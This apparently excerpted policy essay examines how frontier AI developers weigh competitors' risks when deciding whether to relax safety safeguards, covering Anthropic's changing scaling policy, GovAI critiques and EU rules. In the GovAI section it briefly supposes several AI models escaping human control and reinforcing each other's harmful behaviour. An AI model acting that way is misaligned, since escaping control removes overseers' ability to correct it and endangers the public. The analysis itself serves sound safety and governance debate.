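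OpenAI's clause sets the strictest conditions for relaxing safeguards. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and announce the change. It must still be more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but still says some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry uses them.

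Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Outsiders then have a harder time noticing a favourable result, because the company never has to announce that it has relaxed anything. Microsoft's and Amazon's baselines can also rise without any change to the documents, since "existing tools" now include much better AI than in early 2025.

Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, the test would not count either of two equally capable models from different companies as critical, even if each could help someone build a weapon, because the other exists. GovAI says it is unclear how Meta applies the test. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by Meta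 to stop developing a critical model if it cannot mitigate the risk. For models below the threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release them. GovAI points out that other companies could then cite Meta's release as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

### The case for watching competitors

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain why they take rivals into account. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which no company can secure a safe outcome alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic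 acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

A made-up example shows what the argument requires. A careful developer's models have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the models of each of its two rivals have a 2% chance. Because these risks are small, the total is roughly their sum, 4.5% a year.

| Careful developer's choice | Its own risk | Rivals' combined risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
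| Continue with its safeguards | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Stop, with no effect on rivals | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Stop, and rivals' risk grows by a quarter | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Lower its safeguards to the rivals' level | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Stopping increases total risk only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. That could happen if they gained the careful developer's customers and staff and used the added revenue to move faster. This would be a good reason to keep operating, but not to weaken safeguards, which gives the worst result in the table. To justify weakening them, the company would also have to show that it couldn't otherwise keep its place in the market. Even then, staying with weak safeguards would be better than leaving only if the company's presence kept the rivals' combined risk below 3%.

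Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a careful company can make its rivals safer, and describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and he gives no measure of how much risk it has removed. He also concedes that a company has more influence when it leads but that leading "accelerates the field". If so, a careful company's success could raise every figure in the table.

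Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now wants laws that limit the speed of development, along with testing, audits and evaluators who work inside companies. A binding rule would weaken the case for matching careless rivals, because those rivals would have to improve too.

### When matching a rival raises the total

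GovAI's October 2025 analysis accepts that a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. Its main reply is that companies can rarely tell when their safeguards make so little difference. To know this, a company would have to establish that a rival's model has a dangerous capability, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk.

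Developers find it difficult to assess the risk of even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to its Claude Opus 4 model before it had determined whether the model needed them, because testing near the threshold took so long. Judging a competitor's model from outside is harder. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure may underestimate the ones it can see.

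For deliberate misuse, GovAI gives three conditions that must hold if total risk is to stay the same when a company copies an equally capable rival's weaker safeguards:

1. Would-be attackers know about the rival's risky model.
2. They can switch to it easily.
3. Using both models together gives them no extra help.

GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and all of them use a popular model that refuses. Only 20 know that a less famous model would help. If the popular model's developer weakens its safeguards to match, the number who can get help rises from 20 to 100, even though the popular model is no worse than its rival. Switching models can also be difficult, since running a downloadable model may require expensive computers. Two models with different strengths may also do together what neither could do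 alone.

The first two conditions are more likely to hold for a government's weapons programme, which can search for the least protected model and afford to run it. The companies' argument is therefore stronger for well-resourced attackers than for amateurs. A company could keep its safeguards against amateurs while arguing that stricter safeguards would not stop a government.

For accidents, the argument is weaker because harm grows with the number of users. GovAI's examples are bad health advice, help with a suicide attempt and chatbots that worsen a person's mental illness. Suppose a careful company's model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations, and a rival's once in a million. The careful company has 100 million conversations a day and the rival 10 million, so each produces ten dangerous answers a day. If the careful company adopts the rival's safeguards, its model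 is no more dangerous per conversation than the rival's, but its own total rises to 100 a day and the combined total rises from 20 to 110.

GovAI thinks total risk is even less likely to stay the same when models might escape human control. A second risky model could roughly double the chance of an escape. If several escaped, they could exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour.

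GovAI also compares AI developers to asbestos mines. In its example, a worker works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that its precautions alone would not have saved him, because the other four would still have exposed him. Yet if all five had taken precautions, he would have lived. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. GovAI suggests that a developer could face a similar claim, particularly if it recognised a risk and added safeguards, then removed them because a competitor had none.

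Each developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is enormous. Suppose each of four developers independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 94%. If one developer withdrew, it would still be 87.5%, so each developer's marginal risk is only about six percentage points. If all four instead relied on the same flawed technique, so that either all or none of them would cause a catastrophe, the total risk would be 50% and each developer's marginal risk would be zero.

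Some critics, who draw the analogy with careless laboratories described earlier, conclude that marginal risk should play no part in decisions that could kill large numbers of people. Their objection rules out using marginal risk to judge whether the industry as a whole is safe. It is less persuasive against a company that wants to know what would happen if it alone stopped, because the six points are the correct answer to that question. But the calculation takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the companies could act together.

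### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company could loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

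Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". That criterion was absolute, although the exception for competitors made it conditional. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risk acceptably low.

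In their GovAI commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund explain that the rewrite also reversed the policy's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong planned safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker ones and will add more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This matters because companies know little about each other, and when the evidence about rivals is unclear, the new policy doesn't require the stronger safeguards that the old one kept in place.

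Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying it more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought the old exception gave it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the new public risk reports and Anthropic's commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Anthropic did not lower any existing protections.

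Their other concerns remain. Rivals may copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure, and Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" assumes that nobody can reduce the rivals' risks, but an agreement or a law might. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must add four things to its risk report:

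- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits would come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an outside body that elects some of the directors. The policy does not define "major", so Anthropic itself has to judge when the extra approval is needed.

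Other parts of the policy use a pre-AI baseline. One threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit such an expert, for example if the best AI available were still that of 2023. A rival's stronger model in 2026 therefore does not make this threshold harder to reach.

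Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much the baseline matters. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If a measure of AI development normally grows 9-fold each year, doubling the speed of progress means it grows 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years.

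In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose growth would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the speed of progress compared with the projection without it, but the threshold would not be met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that this trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect accelerating self-improvement. That aim is coherent, but it means that AI can make a very large contribution without meeting the threshold.

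In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

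Anthropic's commitments about competitors also depend on this threshold. If Anthropic has a model that crosses it, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and delay development if necessary. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them or delay. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close behind and lack strong safety measures. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that situation, but a marginal risk argument would also be most tempting then.

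The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praises how much Anthropic discloses, but expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless. He thinks companies should honour thresholds even then, and accept real disadvantages as a result, because companies rushing to release a model can easily find excuses.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk, the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Assessing absolute risk is a useful check because Anthropic can't use reckless rivals to excuse its own risks, but it understates the total risk if those rivals are worse. Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it covered, so its case for continuing did not yet depend on a comparison with competitors.

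### European rules on similar models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a document developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risk unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to happen, and it must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

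Unlike the American 510(k) route for medical devices, this test bars a developer from using a reference model that it has good reason to consider unsafe. But if the first evaluators missed a danger, the developer could repeat their mistake and avoid the outside review that might have caught it.

The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. GovAI reads this as permission to compare security risks with those of open models, but finds it less clear whether developers may use competitors' models in the same way for other safety measures. The distinction makes sense because a free alternative reduces the harm from theft but not the harm that a company's chatbot does to its own users.

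### Affirmative safety and what it would take to prove

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed an absolute standard as an alternative to judging marginal risk. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. It could not strengthen its case by pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

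A very low probability of catastrophe is hard to prove. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the limit was met. Running 10,000 copies for three years would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same flaws and could fail together. A company therefore has to rely on indirect arguments, for example that its model lacks the skill to cause the harm or that several independent safeguards would all have to fail first.

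Such arguments get harder to make as models improve. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one of its research thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If experts disagree about what a model can do, they will probably disagree even more about the chance that it causes a disaster. A regulator who demanded firm numbers might then reject every advanced model, including ones that would have prevented more harm than they caused.

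Despite these problems, a relative criterion isn't sufficient, because a small addition to an unknown total may still be unacceptable. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, each developer would have to make a "strong argument" that its systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, which is close to affirmative safety. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

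An absolute risk limit for each developer would also have to take into account the number of developers. If ten companies each stayed just below a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and their risks were independent, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need to limit each company to about 1 in 100,000, and lower that limit whenever another company joined.

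### Who gains and who bears the risk

Anthropic concluded in its February risk report that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", largely because operating at the frontier lets it do useful things. This resembles a Kaldor-Hicks claim. Suppose a release is worth $50 to each of 100 million users, or $5 billion in all, but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, which is an average of 100 deaths. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the cost is $1 billion and the release passes easily. But if the victims were random in a world of 8 billion people, non-users would bear about 99% of the risk.

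Non-users can also benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes faster reports on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also counts more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with its models, many of them in software that people use even if they never use a chatbot. These are the company's own examples, and they do not establish how much of the benefit a rival's model would have provided anyway. A developer that subtracts the risk its rivals would have imposed should also subtract the benefits they would have provided.

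Investors and employees have a more direct stake. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, released a statement about the risks of the company's work. It now has more than 1,000 signatories. People who profit from a release have a reason to accept more risk than those who only share the danger, though the sale doesn't prove that Anthropic's safety judgements are wrong. Requiring the trust's approval gives some influence to people other than investors, but the public has no vote.

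Developers could at least report how everyday harms are distributed among users, since these harms are common enough to count. A company that weakened its safeguards to match a rival's could publish the rate of dangerous answers before and after the change, with separate figures for groups such as teenagers and people who mention suicide, because an average could hide harm to them.
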